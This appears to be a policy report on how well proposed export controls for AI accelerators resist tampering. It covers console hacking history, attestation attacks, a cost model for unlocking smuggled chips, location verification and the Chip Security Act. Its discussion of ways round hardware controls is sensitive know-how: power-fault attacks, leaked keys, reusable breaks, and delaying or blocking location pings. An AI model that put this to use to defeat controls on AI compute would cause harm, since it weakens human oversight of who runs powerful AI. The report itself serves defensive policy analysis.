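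Fault attacks and side-channel attacks are hard to classify as board-level or chip-level. A fault attack disturbs a chip's operating conditions so that it makes a mistake, and a side-channel attack infers its secrets from measurements such as its power use. Harrison and colleagues call both board-level, because the chip itself is unaltered. *Analyzing the Attack Surface and Threats of Industrial Internet of Things Devices* (2024) calls them chip-level. Both attacks can defeat a protection inside the die without altering the die, so putting a control there is not enough by itself to secure it.

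Another objection is that no hardware-based protection can survive an attacker who can change the hardware. Harrison and colleagues reply that some parts are less exposed than others, so a die that is hard to attack can check the more vulnerable parts around it.

Many designers assume that nobody will attack the die, because an attack would cost more than it would gain. Tony Chen, a security engineer at Microsoft, said the company did not worry about die-level tampering when it designed the Xbox One games console, since an attack would cost more than several video games. Microsoft did treat "every exposed pin" on the board as a possible target.

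That assumption is less safe for AI accelerators. A $20,000 accelerator costs as much as almost 300 games at $70 each, and O'Gara and colleagues expect that attackers may include states. Harrison and colleagues accept that a state might attack the die and that designers would then need defences there too. They would still protect the board, so that even a state would have to attack the die, which is harder.

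### Five design principles

The protections that Harrison and colleagues recommend follow five principles:

- **Verified code.** A workshop could replace the memory chip that holds a processor's firmware. The processor should therefore check the manufacturer's digital signature on the firmware before running it. The first part of the check has to be fixed in the die, where nobody can replace it.
- **Encrypted secrets.** Secret keys should stay inside the chip, and any other secret should be encrypted before it crosses the board.
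- **Authenticated components.** Chips should prove their identities to one another with secret keys before they cooperate, so that a substitute without the right key is useless.
- **Protected data.** A processor should be able to detect changes to data that it has stored in outside memory or received from another chip.
- **Restricted devices.** If a processor has to work with devices that it can't authenticate, the design should limit which parts of its memory they can reach.

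Some of this protection is easier to provide in an H100 than in a gaming card, because data can travel between the H100's die and its main memory without leaving the package.

An important advantage of these principles over inspection is that the size and position of an alteration do not matter. If two chips exchange encrypted and signed messages, a device on the wire between them can't read the messages or change them unnoticed, even if it is hidden between the layers of the board, where an inspector might miss it.

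The protections also keep working after the hardware is sold. Once inspectors can no longer reach the hardware, its only other defences are built-in sensors.

### What cryptography cannot protect

Cryptography works only between parts that can do the calculations. Power regulators, buttons, analogue sensors and simple reset circuits cannot sign their outputs, so an attacker can interfere with these inputs to the processor, which may have no way to detect it.

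Designers can make this kind of interference harder. Harrison and colleagues suggest filtering the power and reset signals inside the chip and repeating important checks at unpredictable intervals. These measures only make an attack less likely to succeed, whereas a well-implemented signature check gives much firmer protection against forged code.

Outputs can also be unprotected. In one experiment, researchers altered an analogue circuit so that a cooling fan stopped after running for a while. Cryptography could not have prevented this, nor can it stop someone from destroying a board with high voltage. These attacks matter a great deal to a military customer who fears sabotage, but they matter much less for AI chip controls, because the owner of a smuggled accelerator wants it to keep working.

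The owner might, however, want to cut the accelerator off from the outside world. A signature can stop the owner from forging a chip's report, but it can't ensure that the report arrives. Blocking messages helps the owner only against controls that rely on the chip's reports. If a chip needs a valid authorisation to keep working, blocking its messages also blocks the authorisation.

Sensors can fill some of the gaps. For example, an enclosure with an electrical mesh can detect a break-in, and the device can then erase its keys. Harrison and colleagues recommend such measures for analogue parts and as a second line of defence, but the evidence that they work is as limited as the evidence for board inspection.

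### A review of more than fifty attacks

To test their argument, Harrison and colleagues reviewed more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, including some that researchers had only proposed. They sorted the attacks by which of the five principles the design had failed to follow, and added a sixth category for attacks that following the principles could not have stopped. They concluded that sound design and careful implementation could have prevented most of the attacks.

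Many of the designs had little protection against tampering. Voting machines from the early 2000s ran whatever code was in their memory chips, and researchers got one to play chess. Fingerprint readers in phones and smart cards sent unprotected data to the processor. The American spying devices listed in a leaked catalogue relied mostly on similar weaknesses.

Bloomberg's disputed 2018 article "The Big Hack" alleged that someone had hidden tiny spy chips on server boards. The article gave too few details for Harrison and colleagues to analyse the alleged chip, so they looked at versions that researchers had built to show how it might have worked. The simplest way to stop these was to make the servers' management processors verify their firmware and require a password.

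The most relevant cases for AI controls involve trusted platform modules (TPMs), security chips that store secrets and can attest to what software a computer is running. They are often separate components on the computer's board. Researchers found several ways to make a TPM attest to software that the computer was not running. Harrison and colleagues blame the connection between the TPM and the rest of the computer, because the TPM did not verify what it was communicating with or whether the messages had been changed. A later version of the TPM standard offered encryption and authentication for this connection, but as of 2018 almost no drivers used them.

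The TPM's designers had said that they did not aim to resist physical tampering. Harrison and colleagues suspect the same of the designers of most of the other systems, since board-level security is expensive and many manufacturers had no commercial reason to pay for it. The review is therefore good evidence that many successful attacks needed no access to the die and that known methods would have stopped them.

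Harrison and colleagues provide only limited evidence that a company that tries to prevent board-level attacks will succeed. They count implementation mistakes as preventable, along with design flaws, but it's easier to see how to prevent an attack after someone has published it. Apart from some small embedded processors, they found only two systems that were designed to resist board-level attacks and failed, the original Xbox and the Xbox 360. Their main example of success was the Xbox One, so the record of serious attempts is short and comes mostly from one company, Microsoft.

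### How Microsoft closed the market for modchips

Microsoft has had a strong commercial reason to protect its consoles. Manufacturers sell consoles below cost and recover the money through game royalties, so piracy can be very expensive for them. For years, hobbyists and small traders fitted consoles with modchips, added components that bypass the manufacturer's restrictions.

In the original Xbox, Microsoft sent a secret key across the board unencrypted because it assumed that amateurs could not afford equipment fast enough to read it. Hackers read the key and published it. Microsoft then changed the key but not the hardware, so hackers could get the new key in the same way. They also found several other flaws, and modchips for the console followed.

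The Xbox 360 had a much better design, but mistakes in its software, processor and disc drive still allowed physical attacks. Microsoft fixed them over a series of hardware revisions, and hackers got around many of the fixes. One revision moved a vulnerable connection from the board into a component's package, but hackers still reached it, so a package evidently doesn't protect a connection as well as a die does. According to Harrison and colleagues, no known physical attack worked on the final revision.

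The Xbox One, released in 2013, treated every component outside its main chip as untrustworthy except the disc drive's controller, which verified its own firmware. The console's secrets stayed in a dedicated security processor inside the main chip, where even the central processor could not read them. Games, system functions and hardware drivers ran separately, with different encryption keys for their memory. As of 2025, Harrison and colleagues knew of no modchip for the console.

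This history supports the argument, but it shows only that fewer methods worked, not how many modchips people bought, and hackers may have had other reasons to lose interest in the Xbox One. Microsoft also needed three generations of consoles to achieve this. The manufacturer of an AI accelerator could start from those lessons and from security features now common in commercial chips, but smugglers might move large numbers of chips before it could fix its mistakes in new hardware.

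### The consoles that fell in 2026

At a conference in March 2026, less than a year after Harrison and colleagues' paper appeared, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated an attack that gave full control of the Xbox One, including its security processor. It had taken more than 12 years for anyone to hack the console properly (Pure Xbox, 2026). TechSpot reports that Microsoft can't fix the flaw with an update, because it affects code permanently built into the chip.

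Gaasedelen's attack was board-level by Harrison and colleagues' definition, because it disturbed the chip's power supply, one of the inputs that cryptography can't protect, and did not alter the die. Their claim that good design forces an attacker to attack the die itself was therefore too strong even for their best example.

But a repair shop could not yet offer this attack. Gaasedelen had to build custom instruments to develop it. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes it as extremely complex, limited to the original version of the console and impractical for widespread use. TechSpot mentions speculation that someone will turn it into a modchip, which would make the attack reusable by people with much less skill.

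There seem to be no public reports of anyone breaking the security of Microsoft's newest consoles, the Xbox Series X and S, which TechSpot says have an updated design from the same lineage as the Xbox One's. This is only weak evidence that they are secure, since the Xbox One also looked secure until March.

Other consoles fell to software attacks, which require no work on the board:

- **PlayStation 5.** In September, hackers released a jailbreak, a way to run software that the manufacturer has not approved. It worked on almost every firmware version, as TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reports. The exception at the time was version 14.00, which Sony had released that month, according to Aymeric (2026), in *PS5 et PS5 Pro*.
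- **Xbox 360.** A developer released a lasting software modification in October, which Rob (2026), in *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years*, describes. It does not contradict the claim that the final version resists physical attacks.
- **Switch 2.** Nintendo's console was reportedly jailbroken by software alone in October. Nintendo appears to have closed the gap soon afterwards, according to Doolan (2026), in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*.

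AI may be making such flaws easier to find. *Nintendo Switch 2 Defenses Shattered By First Jailbreak Without A Modchip* (Harper, 2026) reports that the hacker who broke the Switch 2 had help from an AI coding agent. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) describes people with little expertise using AI tools to get around consoles' restrictions, though Barr thinks most players will never bother. The buyer of a smuggled accelerator would have much more reason to try than someone who wants free games.

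Sony could respond to the jailbreak with firmware updates. VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026) reports that the latest came out on 3 December and that the known jailbreaks reportedly work only on older firmware. Sony also had a way to make players update, because they needed the November version to play Grand Theft Auto 6. A hacker was telling anyone who wanted a jailbreak not to update any further. The owner of a smuggled accelerator would lose less by following that advice, since a chip on old firmware can still run AI models. A manufacturer that relied on updates to repair a control would need some way to make owners install them.

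Updates can't replace a secret fixed in the silicon. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* reports an alleged leak of keys that the PlayStation 5's processor uses when it starts. The keys do not unlock a console by themselves, but they could help hackers study its start-up code. Sony could change them only in future chips. Giving each AI accelerator its own secret key would be safer, because a leak would then expose only one chip.

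If an accelerator's control lasted as long as the Xbox One's protections, it would still work after the chip had lost most of its commercial value. But it might be broken sooner, because a control on scarce AI chips would probably attract better-funded attackers than the consoles did.

### Processors that already offer attestation

AI accelerators and server processors are closer than consoles to the hardware that governments want to control. In 2025, researchers reported physical attacks on commercial processors that offer attestation, and these attacks are the strongest objection to relying on the existing security features of such chips.

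A better design might have resisted, as Harrison and colleagues could reply, but a regulator has to work with the chips that companies actually make. Attestation was developed largely to protect customers' data on rented computers, where the cloud company is supposed to keep strangers away from the machines. But the person holding a smuggled accelerator is the attacker, a concern Tee and Happel also raise about Nvidia's attestation system.

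The attacks mean that the word "attestation" on a data sheet is poor evidence that a chip is secure against tampering by its owner. A regulator would need to know which physical attacks the manufacturer designed against and whether independent researchers have tried them. The attacks do not show that every control built on attestation would fail, or that ordinary workshops could defeat one.

### A processor on a new board

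A component transplant, like those done in factories that rebuild gaming cards, separates a processor from almost everything else on its original board. Whether a protection survives the transplant depends mainly on where it is located and whether the processor needs it to work.

| Where the protection is | What happens when the processor moves |
|---|---|
| Entirely inside the die | It moves with the processor |
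| In a separate chip that the processor can work without | It stays behind and no longer restricts the processor |
| In a separate chip that the processor must authenticate | The processor does not work without that chip or an approved replacement |
| In sensors or an enclosure around the board | It stays behind, unless the processor treats its absence as tampering |

Moving a chip to a new board would not remove a control inside the die, but it might make the control easier to attack. The control still relies on the board for power and other simple signals, and a workshop that designs its own board can manipulate all of these. Harrison and colleagues mention that a sophisticated attacker may move a chip to a special board to extract its secrets.

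A control that requires a second chip is only as secure as the weaker chip. Each Xbox 360 shared a secret key with its disc drive, so a substitute drive should not have worked. But early drives protected the key badly, and hackers extracted it and used it to make the console accept drives with altered firmware. The same could happen if an accelerator manufacturer put strong protection in the processor but a cheap security chip beside it.

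Tying a processor to particular components also obstructs legitimate repairs. Smartphone manufacturers have tried to make phones authenticate their parts, but Harrison and colleagues say that right-to-repair laws have prevented this. Accelerators are expensive, so owners will want to reuse a working processor when its board fails. If the processor could not run on another board, a fault in a cheap component could make it worthless.

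A processor might instead detect that it had been moved, for instance by measuring the electrical characteristics of its surroundings. Harrison and colleagues propose researching this and expect it to need different sensors from those used to detect other kinds of tampering. The check would also have to allow for changes caused by years of heat and wear, or the processor might shut down while still on its original board.

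To allow legitimate repairs, the manufacturer would need a way to approve a processor's new board. It could issue a signed authorisation after checking who owned the chip, but smugglers would then have a reason to pose as honest customers with broken hardware.

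## When altering a chip pays

A workshop that can get past a control will do so at scale only if the altered chips are worth more than the work costs. Designers of smart cards, such as bank cards, face the same calculation. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021) notes that attacking hardware usually takes more knowledge and equipment than attacking software, and that the rewards may not justify the cost.

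### The cost condition

Whether altering AI accelerators pays depends on seven quantities:

- *F* is the fixed cost of finding a way past the protection.
- *N* is the number of chips that workshops then alter.
- *c* is the cost of labour, parts and equipment for each chip.
- *y* is the share of chips that the work ruins.
- *L* is the value lost with each ruined chip.
- *P* is the expected penalty per chip, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size.
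- *V* is the gain per chip, or how much more an altered chip is worth than a locked one.

Alteration pays when:

*F*/*N* + *c* + *yL* + *P* < *V*

A ruined chip brings no gain, so *L* has to be the full value that the chip would have had after a successful alteration.

In an invented example, a locked accelerator costs $10,000 and would be worth $30,000 without its control, so *V* is $20,000 and *L* is $30,000. Finding a way past the control has a fixed cost of $5 million. Each chip then needs $2,000 of work, one in ten is ruined, and nobody is punished. The ruined chips add an average of $3,000 per chip, which brings the variable cost to $5,000. That leaves $15,000 per chip to pay back the $5 million, so alteration pays above about 333 chips.

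If the work cost $25,000 per chip, it would never pay. Every chip would lose money, and a bigger order would only lose more.

| Change to the example | Alteration pays above |
|---|---|
| None | 333 chips |
| Fixed cost of $50 million | 3,333 chips |
| 40% of chips ruined | 833 chips |
| Expected penalty of $10,000 per chip | 1,000 chips |
| Work costs $16,000 per chip | 5,000 chips |
| Work costs $25,000 per chip | Never |

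A high fixed cost makes small orders unprofitable, but governments worry most about large ones. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. At that volume, a fixed cost of $5 million adds only $500 per chip. Petrie's main hypothetical attacker is a secret project with about $1 billion. Even if the project spent all of that on finding a way past the control, it would break even in the example at about 67,000 chips, less than half of the 140,000 smuggled in 2024 by one estimate.

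A control meant to stop mass use must therefore keep the cost of altering each chip high. In the example, labour, ruined chips and penalties would have to total $20,000 per chip. If labour still cost $2,000 and there were no penalties, the alteration would have to ruin 60 per cent of the chips.

### Why a reusable break is the main danger

A break that works cheaply on every chip of the same design replaces a per-chip cost with a fixed cost. If the break needs only software, the chips' owners may not need a workshop.

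Other people can also copy a break. After hackers published the original Xbox's secret key, nobody else had to pay to find it. For anyone who copies a published break, *F* is close to zero, and altering even a single chip may pay. A company might hesitate to invest $5 million in a break it expected others to copy, but the prospect of copying would not deter a state, or a researcher who wanted recognition rather than sales.

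Some reusable breaks would not require altering a chip. In Petrie's design, each accelerator needs regular licences signed with a private key that the authorities hold. Anyone who stole that key could issue unlimited valid licences. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys, and giving different batches of chips different keys. Smaller batches reduce *N*. With the example's figures, spending $5 million to steal the key to a batch of 300 chips would not pay off. However, a thief who could steal one key might be able to steal them all.

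Petrie's main design also stores no secrets on the chip. The chip needs only a public key to check a licence, and an attacker gains nothing by reading that key. If a design needs secrets, Petrie would make each one unique.

The thousands of small security blocks in Petrie's design make physical attacks expensive, but they would not help against a logical flaw that every block shared. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block in each chip, including some that do not use cryptography.

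A manufacturer can limit the damage from a break by fixing the flaw quickly, which caps the number of vulnerable chips. But if the flaw is in the silicon, chips already sold will keep it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calculates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A break found late in a chip's life could still pay, since even five-year-old A100s were worth up to about $10,000 each in China at the server prices Tom's Hardware reported in June.

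### Public figures for the variables

No public source gives all the numbers needed to apply the condition to a real control. The closest figures come from repairs, resale prices and prosecutions.

| Variable | Closest public figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| *F* | None | Petrie's $1 billion is an assumption about the attacker's budget, not an estimate of the cost |
| *c* | $1,400–2,800 for a repair at one Shenzhen firm | Defeating a control may be much cheaper or dearer than a repair |
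| *y* | None | Reports on the factories that rebuild gaming cards give no figures for ruined chips |
| *L* | About $30,000 for an H100 | The price dates from 2023, and newer chips cost far more in China |
| *P* | Fines, seizures and prison terms in the United States | Nobody knows the chance of being caught |
| *V* | The extra price of a restricted chip in China | Part of it pays for smuggling |

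*F* and *c* may both be falling. O'Gara and colleagues note that the microscopes and ion-beam tools used to examine and alter dies are getting cheaper, and that machine learning has improved side-channel attacks. But newer chips have smaller features and more layers of wiring, which make a particular security circuit harder to find.

*V* changes fastest. Servers with Nvidia's B300, a successor to the B200, cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025. By the end of April they cost about 7 million yuan, or $1 million, compared with an American list price of about $550,000, according to The Next Web (2026), which cites Reuters. The difference was about $56,000 for each of the server's eight processors, up from less than $3,000 a few months earlier at the same exchange rate. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidias B300 server at US1 million in China* attributes the rise to strong demand and a crackdown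 on smuggling.

Prices then rose much further. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported server prices of up to $3.4 million in November, five to six times the American price. That is a difference of about $350,000 per processor, based on the highest price rather than a typical sale.

April's prices would change the result of the invented example. A working B300, with its share of the server, was then worth about $125,000 in China. If the whole $56,000 difference were the gain from altering a locked one, and the other figures stayed the same, alteration would pay for orders above about 120 chips. Even at $25,000 per chip, the cost that ruled it out before, it would pay for orders above about 270. At November's highest price, a workshop could spend about $300,000 on each chip.

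A control strong enough at 2025 prices might therefore be too weak at 2026 prices. Successful border enforcement makes this problem worse because it raises the price of the chips that still get through, which increases the reward for unlocking them.

These price differences probably overstate *V*, because a buyer would also have to pay a smuggler to deliver a locked chip. But if the controls worked, unlocked chips would become scarcer, and their price might rise again.

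*V* also depends on the buyer's alternatives. The American rule of November 2026 made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, which should make smuggled ones more attractive. But it left some data centres with chips they no longer needed. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that sellers were offering thousands of B300s originally meant for data centres that serve Chinese customers. If smugglers obtained many of these, prices in China could fall.

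### Who would be punished

BNN Bloomberg reports that neither selling nor repairing Nvidia GPUs is illegal in China, so *P* may be close to zero for a workshop there. Large Chinese companies have more to lose, and The Standard reports that many avoid holding Nvidia hardware directly on their books because they fear American sanctions. They may be able to pass some of that risk to a less visible company that owns the hardware for them.

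Outside China, the penalties can be substantial. Onur Aksoy received a prison sentence for selling counterfeit Cisco equipment and agreed to pay $115 million, or roughly $1,000 to $6,000 per imported device. The expected penalty was lower because he might never have been convicted.

Controls that only report would work mainly by raising *P*. CSET concludes that location verification would help enforcement by "generating leads and imposing costs on chip smugglers", but warns of significant shortcomings.

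### Warranties, reliability and large clusters

An altered chip may be worth less than an untouched one, which would reduce *V*. Losing Nvidia's warranty would matter only to a buyer who could have bought a licensed chip instead, because a smuggled chip has no usable warranty in China anyway.

Losing updates could matter more over time. If an update would restore the control, the owner has to keep the old firmware and might eventually be unable to run new software.

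Poor reliability could cost even more. If alteration halved the working life of the $30,000 chip in the invented example, and so halved its value, the gain per chip would fall from $20,000 to $5,000. Alteration would then pay only above about 3,300 chips, ten times as many as before.

Failures also cause more trouble in a large cluster, where thousands of accelerators work on the same calculation. O'Gara and colleagues note that false alarms from tamper sensors could disrupt a cluster even if they were rare for any one chip. Likewise, if alteration caused one extra failure per chip per year, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about 27 extra failures a day. A company running small models on separate servers could tolerate this more easily, since each failure would affect only one server.

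But a large cluster of matching chips can be worth more than the same chips used separately. O'Gara and colleagues say that developers of the most advanced AI models typically train them on large numbers of chips, such as more than 100,000 H100s. For such a developer, *V* may rise with *N* while the fixed cost per chip falls.

That advantage disappears if altered chips can't work together. O'Gara and colleagues describe encrypting the connections between accelerators, partly so that regulators could limit how many a developer may link. If an altered chip couldn't join such a network, its owner could use it only for smaller jobs. Designers could therefore make alteration less profitable without making it harder.

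### Three classes of adversary

The people who might attack a control differ in their resources and in what they stand to gain. Ansari divides them into three classes:

- **Commercial actors** want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules. Ansari expects them mostly to exploit weaknesses in firmware and licence checks, which existing protections can largely address.
- **Well-resourced non-state groups** operate in countries that tolerate them. They could carry out some physical attacks, but Ansari expects these to be "selective rather than industrial".
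- **States** have laboratories that can alter circuits inside a die or reconstruct a chip's design.

For the first two classes, Ansari argues that a control needs only to make evasion more expensive than compliance. For states, it should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. Ansari compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material.

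Chinese workshops only partly fit the first class. They work for profit, but they have the equipment to alter boards, and the counterfeiters who supplied Aksoy added components to get around Cisco's checks. It would be risky to assume that commercial attackers will use only software.

Ansari's standard for the first two classes also assumes that the buyer can comply. A company that wants to avoid a licence fee can still choose to pay it, but a Chinese buyer whom American law bars from owning a B300 does not have that option, and may be willing to pay far more than any licence fee for an altered one.

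### Whether physical attacks scale

Ansari argues that die-level attacks "do not scale" because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is "economically implausible", even for highly capable actors. Whether this is right depends largely on how much work each chip needs.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that one edit inside a die takes ten minutes. If a single edit removed the control, one machine could process 10,000 chips in about ten weeks. If each chip had 10,000 security blocks and the attacker had to edit half of them, the same job would take 950 machines a year. Fewer than one chip in a hundred would also survive all 5,000 edits, even if each edit had a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the chip intact.

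Ansari's claim is therefore convincing for a design like Petrie's, if the blocks share no flaw, but much less convincing for a control that depends on one circuit. Petrie's design may also need more silicon than planned. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for protection against side-channel and fault attacks. But the blocks would take up so little of the die that making them several times larger might still be practical.

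Making a design more secure has other drawbacks for the manufacturer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that security problems are especially severe when the same chip both runs AI models and verifies how they are used, because tightening security might delay or change production of the whole chip. One hardware security expert told its authors that it was "very difficult" to persuade companies to give up performance for security.

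States might also accept expenses and risks that no business would. O'Gara and colleagues use a classification that includes "openly adversarial" settings, where attackers will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out. A state in that position could pay for ruined chips and ignore the threat of punishment. At $100,000 per chip, altering 10,000 chips would cost $1 billion, and a government might consider that worthwhile for military or strategic reasons. B300 prices in November suggest that some private buyers might also pay that much per chip.

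A state may also need only a few chips, since a few dozen accelerators would be enough to run some military AI systems. A control designed to stop the misuse of 10,000 chips would not have failed if a state unlocked those few. The greater risk is that the laboratory would learn something from them that worked on every chip of the same design, so the state could unlock others without repeating the physical attack on each one.

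Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat by compromising the supply chain than by attacking individual chips. Someone who secretly changed the design, or tampered with production at the factory or during packaging, could weaken every chip in a production run. Like a reusable break, this would have a high fixed cost and almost no cost per chip, and workshops would not have to alter anything.

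Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of the finished chips to examine their circuits. A small sample could be enough, because a change to the whole production run would be present in every chip. But the inspectors would have to recognise the change among billions of transistors, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that the complexity of modern chips hinders attackers but also makes hidden circuits harder to find.

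## How proposed chip controls stand up to tampering

How hard a control is to defeat depends on what it has to keep secret or intact. A registry can fail without anyone touching a chip, while an off-switch spread across the die might require thousands of separate edits to disable. The proposals that look hardest to defeat are mostly the furthest from production.

### Registries and inspections

Under a registry of exported chips, inspectors check the machines in a data centre against the registry's entries. This doesn't limit who can run a chip, so there is no restriction for a workshop to remove. The scheme depends instead on matching each entry to a physical chip, which inspectors can do reliably if they can get a trustworthy identity from the die, but not if they read a sticker. The alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro-related case show how the scheme could fail, with inspectors finding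 a match for every entry while the real machines are in another country.

Advance notice of inspections makes deception easier. The Chip Security Act, the main American bill on tracking AI chips, would accept "periodic" inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could move incriminating hardware before inspectors arrived, and notes that nuclear inspectors make surprise visits as well as scheduled ones. Rehman has no legal experience, but the objection is sound. An owner with enough notice might also borrow working servers to replace missing ones, although inspectors who checked electronic identities would notice the substitution.

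CSET assessed the verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability of methods for locating chips, and found physical inspections and timed messages, or "pings", the most feasible. Pings were more robust than inspections by video or mail and than inventory-management tools. They also cost less than physical inspections as the number of chips grows. But physical inspections need no new technology and could begin wherever owners and host governments agree.

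### Location verification

Ping-based checks rely on landmark servers, trusted computers at known places. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, the delay in a chip's reply lets officials "rule out that the chip is further away" than its intended buyer. GPS would be a poor substitute because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes both methods as relatively mature, but a method that works well in ordinary use may still fail against an owner who wants to defeat it.

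No signal can travel faster than light, so a fast reply is strong evidence that whatever holds the chip's key is nearby. A slow reply is ambiguous, because an owner can delay it deliberately and a congested network could cause the same delay as a move to another country.

The signing key is the most important secret, and it should never leave the die. The board only carries messages, so a workshop that altered the board could delay or block a reply but couldn't forge one. Tee and Happel proposed GPU fingerprints because of the danger that someone could extract the key. If that happened, the check could fail without anyone noticing. Blocking replies is much easier, but officials can see that the replies are missing.

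Location checks might work on chips already in use. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the chips have the necessary communication hardware, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but that Nvidia would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. The tool is little evidence that smugglers would find location reports hard to fake, because the customers who install it want accurate readings.

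CSET concluded in September that the United States could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and that it would help enforcement. It also warned that underappreciated shortcomings limit the method's effectiveness and net value. It recommended a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to investigate leads. Pings can cover a large fleet cheaply, but if a chip doesn't respond, someone has to visit the data centre to find out whether the chip has been stolen, broken or unplugged.

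Repairs alone could produce many leads. If GPUs need repair every two to five years, as industry sources told Reuters, and each repair takes a month, about 16,000 to 40,000 chips in a fleet of a million would be offline for repair at any time. Smuggled chips could go unnoticed among them unless owners reported their repairs and someone checked the reports.

A chip's failure to respond is also useful evidence only if someone knows where the chip should be. CSET therefore proposes that a single body track each chip's intended location, even if the chip changes hands several times. This body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the chip's designer or a trusted third party. CSET also proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, and that companies be allowed to try different methods before BIS decides whether to mandate one.

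### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). In June, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In November it was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's version. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chair, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, which was his first signal of support for them, according to Political Wire. Rehman expected the final text of the defence bill that month.

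*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip had gone somewhere it wasn't allowed. The options include on-site audits, pings from landmark servers, and periodic statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, so the mechanism need not be in the chip. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

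The amendment concentrates on detecting diversion, since it does not direct the Secretary to require an off-switch, a geofence that limits where a chip works, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. A duty to report missing chips matters a great deal for such controls, but the text on reporting became weaker. In the committee's version, which Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering. Huizenga's version changed this to "may include". The Secretary could also keep a record of every chip's location and user, but would not have to.

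Within two years, the Secretary would have to assess how vulnerable possible improvements were to tampering and estimate the cost of defeating them at scale. Public sources contain no such estimate, so this could be one of the bill's most useful results. But the estimate could come up to a year after the first mechanisms became mandatory. Rehman calculates that improved mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the bill passed.

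The industry objects that the technology isn't ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could undermine trust in American chips. The association, CCIA and other industry groups asked Congress to have the proposals evaluated with the National Institute of Standards and Technology before imposing any requirements.

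Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's summary, Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures. In technical discussions, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", but they never put it in writing. Nvidia, a member of the association, did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

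Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody has independently confirmed his account of what the representatives said. But the account is plausible, given Fleet Intelligence and the fact that the bill accepts audits and company statements. The association's word "infeasible" doesn't fit an audit well, though it issued its statement three weeks before the committee approved its version of the bill, so it may have been objecting to stricter wording. Its word "untested" is fairer, because even if Nvidia is right that its chips can answer a ping, the public doesn't know how well the answers would resist tampering by an owner with a laboratory.

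The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost BIS $12 million through 2031, to pay the equivalent of ten extra employees to write rules, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. It includes little about the cost to companies, because federal law does not count new conditions on an export licence as a mandate. It also assumes that very few additional people or companies would face penalties, in which case the reports would do less to deter smugglers.

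### Licences enforced by firmware

An expiring licence can restrict a chip even in a country where no official will investigate a chip's disappearance, because an owner who hides the chip also cuts off its supply of licences. Petrie proposed enforcing such licences with firmware that uses the security hardware already in chips, as the fastest way to deploy an off-switch with some hardware protection.

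A workshop could replace the firmware stored on the board, so the die itself has to check the firmware's signature. It also has to stop the owner from changing the key that verifies licences or resetting the record of how much of a licence remains. Only the private key that signs licences has to be secret, and the authorities keep it.

Petrie acknowledges that firmware-based designs could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks on single points of failure. If an attack succeeded, the chip would run without a licence, and outsiders might not know. The damage would depend on whether attackers needed to do laboratory work on each chip or could reuse the same break on others.

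A licence that expires on a set date needs a clock the owner can't control, and one that covers a fixed amount of computation needs a trustworthy meter. According to Ansari, the H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips, so adapting these counters would be the cheapest approach. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner and would use them for domestic regulation of cooperative cloud companies.

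Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Computation meters in general fall under "requires R&D", the second-lowest rating, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. Simple licence checks could come sooner because they need less new hardware, but they would do little about chips that smugglers already have, since smugglers have no reason to install firmware that restricts their chips.

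Congress may debate operating licences for advanced GPUs next year. Newsroom America reports that Foster plans a bill that would require these licences and a system to verify them before a chip could connect. The bill would be much stricter than the Chip Security Act, which leaves a diverted chip running.

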